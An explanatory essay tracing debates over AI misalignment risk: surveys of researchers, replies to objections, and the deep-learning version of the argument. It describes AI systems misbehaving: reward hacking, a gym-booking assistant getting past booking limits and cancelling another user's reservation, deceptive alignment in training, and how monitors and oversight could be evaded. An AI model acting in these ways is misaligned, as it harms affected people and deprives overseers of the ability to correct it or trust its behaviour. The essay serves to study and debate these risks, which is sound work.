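Seventeen researchers said they worried more about people misusing AI to do harm than about AI with the wrong goals. Eleven thought AI less dangerous than other large risks. Russia invaded Ukraine during the weeks of the interviews, and several researchers brought up the war, so they may have been thinking about nuclear weapons more than usual. Worrying more about misuse affects what a person thinks is worth working on, but it doesn't refute the danger-by-default argument.

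### Which researchers agreed

The table shows the share of researchers in each research area who never called the argument valid. The analysts took the areas from the researchers' websites and Google Scholar pages, and a researcher could belong to more than one area.

| Research area | People (approximate) | Did not accept the alignment argument | Did not accept the shutdown argument |
|---|---|---|---|
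| Computing | 6 | 67% | 33% |
| Language processing | 11 | 58% | 45% |
| Computer vision | 19 | 57% | 47% |
| Mathematics or theory | 16 | 56% | 44% |
| Deep learning | 25 | 35% | 32% |
| Reinforcement learning | 19 | 30% | 42% |
| Near-term safety and related work | 17 | 18% | 29% |
| Statistical inference | 9 | 12% | 22% |

Most reinforcement-learning researchers accepted the alignment argument, perhaps because they train agents with rewards and often see them earn the reward in unwanted ways. Computer vision researchers were the least likely to have heard of AI safety. But most of the groups are tiny, and the results depend on who is counted in each. When the analysts used people's own descriptions of their work, the share of deep-learning researchers who did not accept the alignment argument rose from 35 to 55 per cent. In a separate analysis, *Predicting researcher interest in AI alignment*,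 Gates calls the comparison between fields chaotic and distrusts most of it.

Gates found a somewhat clearer pattern among universities. Researchers who accepted both arguments tended to work at higher-ranked ones, with a correlation of 0.37, where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one. They also tended to have more widely cited papers. The analysts compared a great many pairs of variables without correcting for the number of comparisons, so some pairs will look related by chance. Advocates therefore can't safely conclude from these results that better researchers find the case more convincing. Age made little difference, as did whether researchers worked at a university or a company.

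People who expected AGI to arrive eventually were more likely to accept the arguments, and Gates calls this belief roughly a prerequisite for concern. But many people who expected AGI still rejected at least one of the arguments.

### What they would need before working on safety

About three quarters of the researchers had heard of AI safety, and 41 per cent had heard of AI alignment. Of the 51 who gave a clear answer about whether they would work on the long-term problem, three already did, 13 were interested on some condition, and 35 said no.

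Nearly all of the 13 wanted to learn more, or needed a specific research question or some incentive. Most of those who said no had other priorities and skills, or did not see themselves as at the forefront of AI. Some wanted to see examples of the problem in existing systems first. One person had tried long-term safety research and found it depressing without colleagues who shared the interest.

Among the 50 people who answered both questions, 68 per cent of those who accepted the alignment argument said no to working on the problem, compared with 69 per cent of those who did not accept it. The comparison is skewed because Gates tended to skip the question about working on the problem with people who rejected the arguments or thought AGI impossible, so as not to frustrate them. The sceptics who were asked were probably more receptive than the rest.

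Gates suspected that researchers had understood the question as asking whether they were free to take on a project close to their existing work. If so, advocates need to offer concrete problems that suit a researcher's skills, as *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* did in 2016, because a philosophical case doesn't give an interested researcher anything specific to work on.

### Five to six months later

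On 29 July 2022 Gates emailed 86 of the researchers, leaving out 11 who had agreed in advance to the release of their transcripts. Of the 82 who replied, 42 (51 per cent) said the interview had a lasting effect on their beliefs, and 12 (15 per cent) said it had caused them to take new action at work.

Researchers who reported a lasting effect on their beliefs were not asked which way those beliefs had moved. Of those who had accepted the alignment argument, 45 per cent reported a lasting effect, a smaller share than among the others. The sceptics who reported one may have become more worried, or they may have found better reasons for their doubts. Of the 19 people who had said during the interview that it hadn't changed their minds and who later replied, 37 per cent still reported a lasting effect, so some people must have meant something weaker than a change of opinion.

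None of the 12 people who took new action had expressed interest in safety research during the interview; they had either said no or given no answer. Of those who had said no, 25 per cent later reported acting. If the 11 interested people who replied had been equally likely to act, the chance that none of them did would have been about 4 per cent. The analysts made so many comparisons that a few results this unusual were likely to turn up. Gates did not know what most of the new actions were, and something as small as mentioning the subject to a colleague might have counted.

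Gates had no control group, so nobody knows how many similar researchers would have changed their beliefs without an interview. Between the interviews and the follow-up, AI companies announced the image generator DALL-E 2, the language model PaLM, and Gato, a single network that could play Atari games, chat and control a robot arm. A researcher who took AGI more seriously in July might have credited the interview for a change these systems caused. The researchers also gave their follow-up answers to the person who had interviewed and paid them, so some may have overstated the interview's effect out of politeness.

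Of the 58 people who said whether the interview had changed their mind about anything, 24 (41 per cent) said yes. That share is too high as an estimate for the whole group, because Gates tended not to ask people who seemed unlikely to have changed their minds. But Gates found that those who said yes were much more likely than the others to report a lasting effect months later, which suggests that people who say in conversation that they have changed their minds usually mean it, or at least keep saying so.

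In notes published with the first transcripts, Gates warned young advocates not to assume that the right argument would win over researchers as a group. Established researchers have worked out their own views of the field, and Gates thought changing those views took a dialogue suited to the individual. Gates also compared the interviews to therapy, in which the relationship between two people affects how open they are, however good the arguments. If that is right, another interviewer with the same script might get quite different results.

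Gates later founded Arkose, a nonprofit that supports machine-learning researchers interested in AI safety, according to FAR.AI's page *Vael Gates*. The transcripts became the basis of a later survey and the source of the objections in an interactive guide with prepared replies, which the team announced in February 2023 in *“AI Risk Discussions” website*.

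## 2023: The replies prepared for the most common objections

Lukas Trötzmüller wrote most of the guide, and Gates advised him and wrote some of it. They wanted it to work like one of Gates's interviews, letting AI researchers spend their time on the objections they held. Trötzmüller had also interviewed 22 effective altruists, members of a movement that looks for the most effective ways to do good, and reported the results in *Why EAs are skeptical about AI Safety* (2022). All 22 either doubted that AGI threatened human existence or thought their movement overrated the threat.

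The guide's five chapters cover when generally capable AI might arrive, the alignment problem, the incentives that would lead an AI to avoid shutdown, the ways AI could do harm, and whether to work on safety. Each chapter opens with an argument and asks whether the reader agrees. Readers who disagree pick an objection from a list and can read a short article that argues against it. They then mark whether they found the article plausible and return to the start of the chapter. The chapter on how AI could do harm has no objections or replies. On the last page, readers see how their answers compare with the average visitor's.

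The guide replies to each objection only once. A reader who finds the reply implausible can mark it so or leave a public comment, but gets no further argument. Trötzmüller had reservations about the guide's rigour and thought some of the arguments could be more solid. Both authors also doubted the format, because readers choose from a few options and then get a lot of text disputing their choice. They thought this might make some readers more resistant, and wondered whether that harm could outweigh the good the guide did. Gates could also ask people what they meant in the interviews, which a fixed text doesn't allow.

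Stampy is a larger collection of prepared answers about existential risk from AI, begun by Rob Miles, who makes videos about AI safety. According to *Stampy's AI Safety Info soft launch*, volunteers built the website, and small teams of paid editors twice spent three months improving and expanding the answers. At the soft launch it had 280 answers, with hundreds more in draft. Trötzmüller and Gates let the project reuse their material. Manifund's *Creating an interactive FAQ to explain existential risk from AI* describes a chatbot that the team was building for rarer questions, which searches the alignment literature and summarises what it finds. One reader tried the introduction as a newcomer would, got stuck on its first claim, that AI systems had grown increasingly capable, and asked, "Capable of what?" The team accepted the criticism and said that it had to balance leaving claims unexplained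 against making the text too long.

Gates's interviewees had often raised the six objections below, and each has a better version than the one people usually give in conversation.

### "Ordinary development will solve it"

Nobody wants to buy an AI that works against its owner, so developers have a reason to learn how to align AI even if no one warns them about catastrophe. The best case for relying on this incentive comes from AI Impacts' 2019 conversations with four people who expected AI to be safe by default: Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher then at OpenAI; the economist Robin Hanson; and Rohin Shah and Adam Gleave, doctoral students at the Berkeley centre that Stuart Russell had founded.

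Rohin Shah summarised the conversations in a newsletter and found that all four were unpersuaded by the traditional arguments for risk and thought sudden jumps in AI's abilities unlikely. They expected the problem to become easier once people had powerful systems to study, and they expected machine-learning researchers to work on it once there was more evidence of it.

Christiano thought that AI risk reduced the expected value of the future by about 10 per cent, and that a concerted effort could halve that reduction. He argued that disaster could be avoided in any of several ways: there might be no problem, a little effort might solve it, or people might agree not to build dangerous systems. Gleave thought there was about a 10 per cent chance that the problem was as hard as a caricature of MIRI's view would suggest. Hanson expected AGI to take centuries. He thought that about a hundred people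 should watch the problem, but that most work on it would be wasted until there was a concrete design to study.

Shah thought there was a roughly 90 per cent chance that AI would not cause extinction by working against people, and AI Impacts' *Conversation with Rohin Shah* (2019) records his reasoning. He argued that an AI could hardly cause extinction without deceiving people, because they would otherwise turn it off. If AI improves gradually, some system will try to deceive people before it is good enough to do much damage. Developers will then notice that it has hidden information, investigate, and correct the cause. As a precedent, Shah pointed to the large amount of fairness research that began after people noticed that AI systems were unfair.

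Advocates reply that developers may correct only the symptom. If a developer penalises a model whenever it is caught lying, the model may learn to be honest or to lie more carefully, and for a while the two look the same. MIRI expects trial and error to produce only solutions that appear to work. Shah knew that many people disagreed with him here, but he could not say why their intuitions differed. His own precedent gives some support to both sides, since companies kept using unfair systems while the research went on. He thought this was right because the systems did more good than harm, but a company could reason the same way about the early signs of something much worse.

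A newer counter-reply is that developers will have AI to help them. In 2025 Yudkowsky and Soares published a book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, arguing that superintelligence built with current methods would kill everyone. *If anyone builds it, everyone will plausibly be fine* answers that developers need only align AI of about human ability and can then use it to work on the rest of the alignment problem. Its example is 10,000 copies of the most competent and trustworthy researchers, each working at ten times human speed, which would do 100,000 years of research every year. The plan assumes that the copies are trustworthy and that somebody can tell good alignment research from bad. Still, human-level AI should be easier to align than superintelligence, and mistakes with it are less likely to be fatal.

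The two sides disagree less than they seem to, because they mean different things by "default". The danger-by-default argument assumes no special precautions. Shah gave his 90 per cent on the assumption that machine-learning researchers would take some, and excluded only extra work by people motivated by concern for the very long-term future. He also doubted the argument itself. In the 2023 podcast *Rohin Shah on DeepMind*, from 80,000 Hours, he said that nobody had very compelling reasons to think AI would be dangerous by default, or that it would be safe. By December 2025 he was head of AGI safety and alignment at Google DeepMind, and he told the same interviewer, Rob Wiblin, that catastrophic misalignment was plausible enough to justify a lot of work but that he did not expect it by default.

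This objection is a good reason to doubt that disaster is nearly certain, but it doesn't justify leaving the work undone, because it relies on a forecast that people will do that work. Shah's optimism also depends heavily on gradual progress, since he estimates a 70 per cent chance of doom if AI's abilities jump suddenly. The difficulty of alignment matters for policy as well. *IABIED Book Review*, an assessment of Yudkowsky and Soares's book, calls it a key crux because there would be reason to stop building superintelligence if alignment is very difficult, and to go ahead if it is easy.

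### "People are misaligned too"

One objection was that an AI whose goals differ from ours need not cause a catastrophe. Employees do not want exactly what their employers want, and politicians do not want exactly what voters want, yet most countries function. Hanson supported this objection with the economics of principal-agent problems, in which one person (the principal) relies on another (the agent) who has different interests and often knows more. A patient can't check a surgeon's judgement, for example, but surgeons do not use this advantage to take their patients' property. Hanson said that in this literature the principal's losses tend to be limited, even when the agent is cleverer, and he saw no reason why a clever AI should be different.

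Shah agreed with almost everything else Hanson said, but thought it "crazy" to claim that losses are limited when the agent is perfectly rational. He and others had looked for papers on the question and found few. The surgeon example suggests why Shah may be right. The patient entrusts only his body to the surgeon. Courts and banks protect his house, and the people who run them are about as capable as surgeons. If an AI could outwit the courts, the patient could lose more than he had entrusted to it.

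People sometimes cite large companies as agents that are already more powerful than any individual and only roughly aligned with the public. But companies consist of people, who compete with each other, refuse orders and talk to journalists. Many copies of one AI might do none of these things. Groups with overwhelming power over others have also often enslaved or killed them, although they had far more in common with their victims than an AI would necessarily have with us.

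The best counter-reply is that an AI plotting against people would also have to contend with other AIs. Competing companies will train many systems, and the plotter would have to deceive the others or win them over, as human conspirators do. Courts and auditors will use AI too. How well this works depends on how different the systems are. If a few companies train nearly all of them by similar methods, the systems may share faults, and a fault that leads one to misbehave could affect millions of copies at once.

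So the objection refutes the claim that any difference in values leads to catastrophe, but it doesn't show that people could tolerate such differences in an AI that nobody could restrain.

### "Testing will catch it"

In some ways developers can test an AI more thoroughly than an employer can test a job applicant. They can put the same model through millions of imaginary situations, including ones too dangerous to stage with people, then change the model and repeat the tests. If it passes them all, an engineer might reasonably trust it.

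How far to trust it is partly a matter of arithmetic. Suppose a model has the same chance p of failing each time someone uses it, and that each use is independent of the others. The chance that it passes n tests without a failure is (1 − p) multiplied by itself n times. To find the highest failure rate that 10,000 clean tests leave reasonably possible, statisticians set that chance at 5 per cent:

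(1 − p)^10,000 = 0.05, so p ≈ 3/10,000

If a model passes 10,000 tests without a failure, the 95 per cent upper bound on its failure rate is about 3 in 10,000. For any large number of clean tests, the bound is about 3 divided by that number. If people then use the model a billion times, a rate of 3 in 10,000 would mean 300,000 failures. The true number may be far lower, or even zero, but the tests can't rule out 300,000. A million clean tests would reduce the figure to 3,000, and a billion to 3.

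The same problem arises with a fault that occurs once in a million uses. Such a fault has only about a 1 per cent chance of showing up in 10,000 tests, but would occur about a thousand times in a billion uses.

For most products this is acceptable. If a model recommends a closed restaurant 300,000 times, it does little harm, and the company can fix the fault after the first complaints. The arithmetic matters when a single failure would be irreversible. To keep the chance of one such failure in a billion uses below 1 per cent, the failure rate would have to be below about 1 in 100 billion. Showing this by testing alone would take about 300 billion tests without a failure.

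All these figures rest on the assumption that the tests are a fair sample of later use. *A Closer Look at Before and After*, an online supplement to Yudkowsky and Soares's book, argues that they cannot be in the most important case, because developers have to align an AI before it is powerful enough to kill them, and the alignment has to last once it is. Karnofsky, in *High-level hopes for AI alignment*, calls this the King Lear problem. Lear had to decide how much power to give each of his daughters after seeing how they behaved while he was still king, and more tests of the same kind would not have helped him. Researchers have also found that models often notice when they are being tested, which makes the tests even less like ordinary use.

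A critic of this argument can answer that engineers always rely on things working in untested conditions. In one critic's example, a machine built in America usually works in Australia. A change of conditions is worrying only if there is some reason for the behaviour to depend on it. There is such a reason in the case of power, since a system with bad goals would gain by waiting until it had power before acting on them, but somebody still has to show that the system is likely to have bad goals. Developers can also give a system slightly more freedom at each stage and watch what it does, instead of handing over full control at once.

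Shah thinks safety advocates overemphasize testing before release. He told Wiblin that AI's abilities improve smoothly enough for developers to roughly predict what the next model will be able to do. But he made an exception for a model's tendency to misbehave, because small changes late in training can alter it greatly, and said developers should test for misbehavior before every launch. If he is right about this, a year of safe use by millions of people is only partial evidence that the next version will be safe.

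Testing is very good at finding common faults, and gradual release helps find many rarer ones. But for a fault that is both rare and irreversible, passing tests can't be the main reason to trust a system. Developers would also need to understand why the system behaves well, in enough detail to predict what it would do with more power.

### "Nobody would choose such an objective"

This was LeCun's complaint in 2019, and several of Gates's interviewees shared it. It has become more convincing since, because developers of language models now train a model on people's ratings of its answers instead of trying to write down everything they want. The model learns to produce answers that people rate highly, and it can pick up a good deal of common sense and ordinary decency this way without anyone defining them.

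But the rating is an objective too. Brookings' *The HAL dilemma* asks what happens when an AI learns that approval matters more than being truthful or helpful. If raters can't recognise a confident false answer and prefer it to an honest "I don't know", training will teach the model to bluff, even though none of the raters chose dishonesty.

A sensible instruction can also leave out something that everyone would take for granted. CSIRO's *AI Alignment* describes an Australian who asked an AI assistant to book gym classes. The assistant found that the booking software did not enforce the limits it showed to human users, and it booked classes further ahead than those limits allowed. When the user asked it to move them up a waitlist, it cancelled somebody else's reservation. The request was sensible, and the user had not told the assistant to take another person's place.

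Choosing an objective does not determine the goal a system ends up with, as the agent that learned to collect keys shows. In *Why AI won't do what we want by default*, Todd describes AI as grown more than built. Two goals that lead to the same behaviour in training earn the same reward, so the reward does not favour either. Even Shah disagrees with most machine-learning researchers on this point. He told 80,000 Hours that training a model on a sensible reward function is not enough to ensure a good outcome.

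An objector could answer that none of this produces a dangerous goal. The gym assistant used a bad method for a harmless purpose, and its developer could train it to respect other people's bookings. In December 2025 Shah argued that companies were training models on tasks that lasted a week at most, so the natural prediction was that models would learn to get rewards quickly and would not form the ambitious, long-range plans that would make power useful to them.

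This is a better argument than the original objection because it is based on what training rewards, not on designers being sensible. But it may not stay true, because companies want AI that can finish longer and longer projects and so have a reason to train it on them. Even now, a model that learns only to get quick rewards may do a great deal of damage in getting them. The advocates' case no longer depends on anyone choosing a bad objective, so LeCun's complaint does not answer it. They still need to explain why the goals a system learns by accident would be so harmful.

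### "Alignment need not be perfect"

One of AI Impacts' counterarguments was that slightly different values may not lead to catastrophe, and that what people care about may be less fragile than advocates assume. A system could fail to share many human values and still never hurt anyone. People rarely get exactly what they intend from a law, an employee or a piece of software, but they usually manage.

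The usual reply is that a small gap between an AI's objective and what people want grows when a powerful system optimizes hard for that objective. Simon Zhuang and Dylan Hadfield-Menell modeled this idea mathematically in *Consequences of Misaligned AI* (2020). In their model, a person values several things, all of which need limited resources, and gives an AI an objective that mentions only some of them. They worked out the conditions under which an AI that pursues any such objective for long enough will make the person's overall situation as bad as it can be.

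Suppose, for example, that the owner of a website cares about how much people use it (a) and how it affects their well-being (b). Improving either takes resources, and there are 10 units to split between them. The true value of the result is a × b, but the AI's objective includes only a.

| What the AI does | Use (a) | Well-being (b) | AI's objective | True value (a × b) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing yet; 6 units are idle | 2 | 2 | 2 | 4 |
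| Puts the idle units into use | 8 | 2 | 8 | 16 |
| Takes 1 unit from well-being | 9 | 1 | 9 | 9 |
| Takes the last unit | 10 | 0 | 10 | 0 |

At first the AI does a lot of good, because it can use idle resources to raise a, which its objective measures, without taking from b, which its objective leaves out. Once the idle resources run out, it can raise its score only by taking from b. The score rises throughout, so an owner who watched only the score would see nothing wrong.

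The result depends on several assumptions. The two goods must compete for resources, and the AI must be able to take resources from the good its objective omits. It must keep pursuing its objective without limit, and that objective must stay the same. Losing one good must also be ruinous however much there is of the other. If the true value were a + b, it would rise from 4 to 10 and stay there, and the omission would do no harm.

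Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell also showed ways to avoid the bad outcome. One is to require the AI to leave unchanged whatever its objective omits. In the example, b then stays at 2 and the true value stays at 16. Another is to let the owner revise the objective as the AI works and start rewarding well-being before it collapses. LeCun had wanted objectives that people could correct, and this second result supports him, provided that the AI allows the correction.

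The best counter-reply is that leaving something out is much worse than getting its importance slightly wrong. Suppose the AI's objective includes both goods but gives use too much weight, so that it maximises a^0.6 × b^0.4. It will choose 6 units of use and 4 of well-being, for a true value of 24 out of a possible 25. People who say that alignment need not be perfect usually have this sort of error in mind. Language models are trained on an enormous amount of human writing, so nearly everything people care about at least appears in their training data, although that does not mean their objectives include it.

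Some writers who take the risk seriously accept part of the objection. *How human-like do safe AI motivations need to be* discusses the fear that training will give AI strange drives that happen to produce good behaviour in training but would be disastrous in a more powerful system. It grants that the concern has force but finds it less worrying than Yudkowsky and Soares do, especially for AI of intermediate ability. This seems reasonable, since a system with fewer options has fewer chances to act on a strange drive in a way that causes a catastrophe.

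Whether "nearly aligned" is good enough depends on what kind of error remains. An AI that values the right things in slightly wrong proportions may be safe even if very powerful. One indifferent to something essential may be safe only while it is weak or while people can still correct it. Nobody can yet inspect a trained model well enough to be sure which kind of error it has.

### "People or other AIs will watch it"

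A bank limits what each cashier can do, keeps records and has other people check them, so it doesn't need to know what its cashiers secretly want. Developers can watch an AI much more closely, because they can record everything it does. They can also use a second AI to read the records, and checking work is often easier than doing it.

Shah, at Google DeepMind, expects to rely on oversight for some time. He told Wiblin that in the medium term the company would probably cite oversight to argue that its Gemini models were safe from misalignment when its own staff used them. He credited Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, with a useful distinction between trusted and untrusted models. Developers are confident that a trusted model will not work against them, often because it is too weak to do so effectively. It can check the work of a stronger, untrusted model and refer anything suspicious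 to a person. The method is attractive because it is meant to work even if the stronger model has bad goals.

Advocates reply that an overseer has to understand what it is looking at. People can check a page of computer code, but not a million pages a day. If they use an AI strong enough to understand the code, they need a reason to trust that AI too. If they use a weaker one, it may miss something important. Either way, oversight gets harder as the systems being overseen become more capable.

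Adding overseers helps less than it might seem to. Three independent checks that each catch 90 per cent of harmful actions would together miss only 1 in 1,000. But if all three miss the same 10 per cent, they do no better than a single check. AI overseers trained on similar data will probably share some blind spots, and nobody knows how many.

Oversight can work without catching everything. An AI would probably need to take many harmful steps to seize control from people, and catching one of them could be enough to make its developers stop and investigate. If overseers have an even chance of catching each step, and the chances are independent, an AI that needs ten steps would complete them unnoticed about once in a thousand attempts. Oversight also only has to work until developers have something better. They could use closely watched AI to do alignment research, then use the results to build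 systems that need less watching.

Current models often write out their reasoning before they act, and overseers can read it. Many researchers worry that this valuable form of oversight could stop working within a year or two. Shah expects it to last longer. In December 2025 his median estimate was four to five years, so he also expects developers to need something else before long.

For systems not much more capable than their overseers, this is probably the best of the six objections, because it does not require anyone to have solved alignment first. It is much weaker for systems that people and their trusted models can no longer follow. It also assumes that companies will act on what they find. Shah said that a model like Gemini is hard to change because it has to meet perhaps a hundred requirements at once, so improving safety can unexpectedly damage something else. Filters outside the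 model are easier to update, so a company that discovers a fault may add a filter and leave the model as it is. That may be a sensible way to stop the harm quickly, but in 2019 Shah had expected researchers to avoid this kind of superficial fix.

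## 2021 to 2024: How the case was rewritten for deep learning, and the critics' answer

Many machine-learning researchers complained that the original case for AI risk described a kind of machine nobody was building. Ngo set out that case in *Disentangling arguments for the importance of AI safety* (2019). According to that case, a superintelligent machine would behave as if it had a utility function, a rule that scores every possible outcome, and would choose the action with the highest expected score, because anything else would be irrational. Nobody could write a utility function that captured what people value, and a machine that maximised any other function hard enough would seize control. It would also improve itself too fast for anyone to correct it.

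Developers build language models differently. They first train a network to predict the next word in a huge amount of text, then train it on people's ratings of its answers. Both stages use gradient descent, which calculates how a tiny change to each of the network's numerical settings, or weights, would affect its score on some examples, then adjusts every weight slightly to improve that score. Nobody writes a utility function, and nothing guarantees that the finished network maximises one. A researcher could therefore accept the old argument but reply that it didn't apply to language models.

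### Yudkowsky's debates with Ngo and Shah

In September 2021 Ngo and Yudkowsky began a long debate in an online chat. Soares moderated, and MIRI later published the transcripts. Ngo, who worked at OpenAI, agreed from the start that aligning an arbitrarily capable AI looked very difficult. He was more hopeful than Yudkowsky because he expected AI to be doing most of the work by the time people needed to align such a system.

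Ngo and Yudkowsky argued about whether an AI could be clever enough to help without being dangerous. Ngo suggested that a system trained mainly to predict the world would lack much of the machinery that people use to pursue goals. He imagined an AI that proved theorems far better than any human but had no goals outside mathematics, and noted that GPT-3 could already do some reasoning without acting much like an agent. Yudkowsky replied that such abilities are hard to separate, just as a system trained to drive red cars well can very nearly drive blue ones. He thought that whatever lets people prove theorems also lets them make tools and manipulate each other. He believed GPT-3 relied on many shallow, memorised patterns, and suspected that making it larger would not be enough to produce AGI.

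Yudkowsky conceded that a shallow system might prove one very hard theorem, and that an AGI at the level of a "village idiot", trained only on subjects like mathematics, would probably not destroy the world. He was more worried about one at Einstein's level. Ngo accepted that GPT-3 supported Yudkowsky in an older argument with Robin Hanson, who had expected AI to need separate training for each subject.

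Neither Yudkowsky nor Ngo changed his mind about whether AI could do alignment research. Yudkowsky thought that whoever built AGI first would have between three months and two years to do something drastic enough to stop others from building a lethal one. Ngo suggested using that time to have AI solve alignment. Yudkowsky thought this was among the most dangerous tasks to give it, because the AI would have to write AI code and understand human psychology in great detail. Ngo called this a crux of their disagreement.

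Later events partly support both of them. AI has since solved decades-old open problems in mathematics without trying to take over the world, as Ngo thought possible. But the models that are best at mathematics also write software and carry out long tasks, so the abilities arrived together, as Yudkowsky expected.

Ngo also questioned Yudkowsky's method. Yudkowsky admitted that he had had little success explaining the theory of intelligence behind his views. Ngo could not tell whether the theory was a precise idea or a suggestive metaphor, so he asked what surprising predictions it had made in advance. In an exchange reprinted with the later discussion between Shah and Yudkowsky, Yudkowsky replied that people trust probability theory for different reasons than they trust Newton's theory of gravity, and that Ngo was asking for the wrong kind of evidence. Even if that is true, a listener still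 needs some way to judge a theory that its author can't fully explain.

Rohin Shah, then at DeepMind, was in "violent agreement" that an AI must reason about consequences and find ways around obstacles to make plans powerful enough to change the world, and that people will build AI that does this. But he was more optimistic than Yudkowsky. He argued that an AI that only states its plans would have to be cleverer to cause extinction than one that acts on them, because people would have to carry out the plan without noticing what it did. He also thought AI might have good enough goals without much effort, and he expected people to agree not to do some of the riskiest things. Yudkowsky replied that a plan strong enough to save the world is dangerous in human hands too. He said that asking for a system able to do such work but weak enough to be safe was like asking for "nonwet water".

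Shah had accepted the second step of the danger-by-default argument, that AI will pursue goals, but doubted the third and fifth. To persuade someone like him, advocates had to explain why deep learning in particular would produce bad goals.

### Steinhardt's engineers and philosophers

In early 2022 Jacob Steinhardt, who teaches machine learning at Berkeley, described two ways of thinking about AI risk in a series of blog posts called *More Is Different for AI*. People who take the engineering approach start from faults in existing systems and ask which will get worse. People who take the philosophical approach start from extremely capable future systems and use thought experiments, such as Bostrom's machine that turns the world into paperclips. Steinhardt found that committed engineers tend to think the philosophers are confused, while committed philosophers think most engineering work is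 irrelevant to the long-term problem.

Steinhardt came from the engineering side, but argued that engineers had their own reasons to take thought experiments seriously. A large amount of something can behave quite differently from a small amount. A little uranium does nothing remarkable, but enough packed together starts a chain reaction. Larger language models had likewise gained abilities that smaller ones lacked, so someone who looks only at today's faults may miss those that appear later. Steinhardt also thought that experimental findings often hold for much larger systems than those tested, which gives philosophers a reason to care about experiments.

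This explains why thought experiments can be useful, but not how to tell good ones from bad ones. One precaution is to build them from things engineers have already seen happen.

### The deep-learning version, step by step

Ngo, Chan and Mindermann (2022) tried to do this in *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective*. They assumed that developers would build AGI by training models first on prediction and then on human feedback, and argued that this would lead to three problems.

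Ngo and colleagues began with reward hacking, in which a system earns a high reward by exploiting a fault in how people give it. In one experiment, human judges rewarded a simulated claw for grabbing a ball. The system learned to hold the claw between the ball and the camera, so that it only appeared to grab the ball. Developers can correct this behavior once they notice it, but Ngo and colleagues expected it to become harder to notice as systems gained *situational awareness*, the ability to use facts about themselves and their circumstances. Such a system could use information about what its supervisors can check to cheat only in ways they can't detect.

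The second problem is that a network may learn bad goals. By their definition, a network plans towards a goal if it consistently chooses behaviour by predicting whether it will lead to outcomes the network favours. It need not be perfectly rational or have a written utility function. Goal misgeneralisation occurs when such a system meets a new situation and competently pursues the wrong goal, like the agent that went on collecting keys it no longer needed. Unlike ordinary incompetence, this problem gets worse as the system understands the world better, because the system becomes better at reaching the wrong goal.

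Ngo and colleagues expected networks to learn whatever goals most consistently accompany reward, and described three ways a bad goal could do so:

- Human raters may make the same mistake on many tasks, so that being convincing earns more than being truthful.
- The network may come to value the reward signal itself.
- Something useful on many tasks, such as money, may accompany reward so often that the network learns to want it for its own sake.

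A bad goal is much more dangerous if it covers long periods and unfamiliar situations. Ngo and colleagues thought networks were likely to learn such broad goals, partly because a goal with fewer restrictions may be simpler for a network to represent. They pointed out that InstructGPT, which OpenAI trained to follow instructions in English, also followed them in French. The developers wanted this obedience, so the example is evidence that goals can become broad, but not that broad goals will be bad.

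The third problem is power-seeking, which could begin during training. Suppose a system's own goal gives it 1 point whenever it does B, but its trainers reward A. It faces 100 more rounds of training, then 10,000 uses in which nobody will correct it. If it does B now, training will start to change its goal. If it does A for 100 rounds, it can keep its goal and collect 10,000 points afterwards. Training will correct a system that cares only about the current round, because it will choose B, but a system that cares about the long run will choose A, and training will reinforce the goal that led it to do so.

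This is deceptive alignment. It requires the system to have a goal that extends beyond training, know that it is being trained, expect its goal to survive, and recognise when training has ended. If any of these is missing, the plan fails or the system has no reason to form it.

Ngo and colleagues said least about what happens after release. They argued that misaligned AGI would take power at humanity's expense, partly because people would try to stop it, but did not identify a specific way it would do so. They still considered deploying such systems an unacceptable risk.

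### Which changes made the case stronger

The table compares the two versions. Each change addresses an objection that advocates had heard for years, though Ngo and colleagues did not write their paper as a point-by-point reply.

| Part of the argument | Older version | Deep-learning version | Objection behind the change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Where the goal comes from | Designers write an objective that leaves something out | The network learns a goal that earned reward in training but differs from the intended one | "Nobody would choose such an objective" |
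| What kind of system it is | An ideal agent that maximises a utility function | A network that plans towards outcomes, and does so more as its tasks get longer | Trained networks are not ideal agents |
| Why it seeks power | Power helps with almost any goal | Power helps with broad goals, and training may reward gaining it | Designers don't choose goals at random |
| Why nobody corrects it | It improves itself too fast | It behaves well in training to protect its goal | Progress will be gradual, and tests will reveal faults |
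| Evidence | Thought experiments | Small failures in trained systems, extended by argument | Nothing like this happens in real systems |

The new account of where goals come from is the clearest improvement, because it applies even when developers choose a sensible objective. The argument is also stronger for no longer assuming that the AI is an ideal agent. But this change weakens its conclusion, because a system that pursues its goal only roughly may never pursue it to the point of ruining humanity.

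The account of power-seeking mostly restates earlier arguments. Ngo and colleagues still relied on Russell's coffee robot and Turner's theorems, adding only that broad goals make power more useful and that training might reward seeking it. The argument about deceptive alignment is partly new. Bostrom had already described a machine that hides a bad goal by behaving well until it is strong enough to pursue it, but the newer argument explains why training might preserve that goal, and researchers can test that explanation.

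The evidence improved more for some claims than for others. The experiments with claws and keys showed that AI systems can exploit their rewards and learn the wrong goals, which many sceptics already accepted. Until the experiments of the next few years, there was much less evidence that systems form long-term goals or deceive people deliberately, the claims sceptics doubted most.

### Grace's gaps in the case

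In August 2022, Katja Grace of AI Impacts published a long list of gaps in the case for risk. For most of them, she described what the world might look like if the gap was real. Her objections about goals apply to both versions of the argument.

Grace pointed out that "goal-directed" covers a wide range. A thermostat pushes a room towards 68 degrees Fahrenheit. A better one might also open the windows, and an extreme one would build a mining empire to pay for more reliable heating. She called systems that push towards a goal without consistently maximising anything pseudo-agents. Such a system might tidy a house by following a huge number of "if X, do Y" rules, with no reason to look for strange new ways to keep it tidy. She argued that buyers may prefer pseudo-agents, just as employers often prefer staff who follow the rules to staff who pursue the company's success in unexpected ways. She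 added that if strong maximisers tend to cause disasters, they should also cause smaller problems that put buyers off.

This is a good reason to doubt that markets will demand the most extreme agents. But as Grace acknowledged, buyers have less reason to avoid systems whose side effects harm other people, so they may choose more agency than is good for everyone.

She also challenged Yudkowsky's claim that human value is fragile. He had argued that an AI whose values left out boredom might repeat one perfect moment forever. Grace replied that human faces are fragile in the same sense, since a face without a nose looks terrible, yet AI image generators almost never leave out the nose. She argued that people make such omissions when they draw a face or write down human values from memory, but that a system that learns from examples makes different and usually much smaller mistakes.

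This is a strong objection to the older argument, which assumed that somebody would write the values down. It is weaker against a system that searches for whatever scores best. An image generator produces typical faces, but a search for the image that a face detector scores highest may find one that looks nothing like a face. Developers of language models use both kinds of training. They train a model to imitate human writing, then to search for answers that earn more reward, and Grace's comparison is more reassuring about the imitation.

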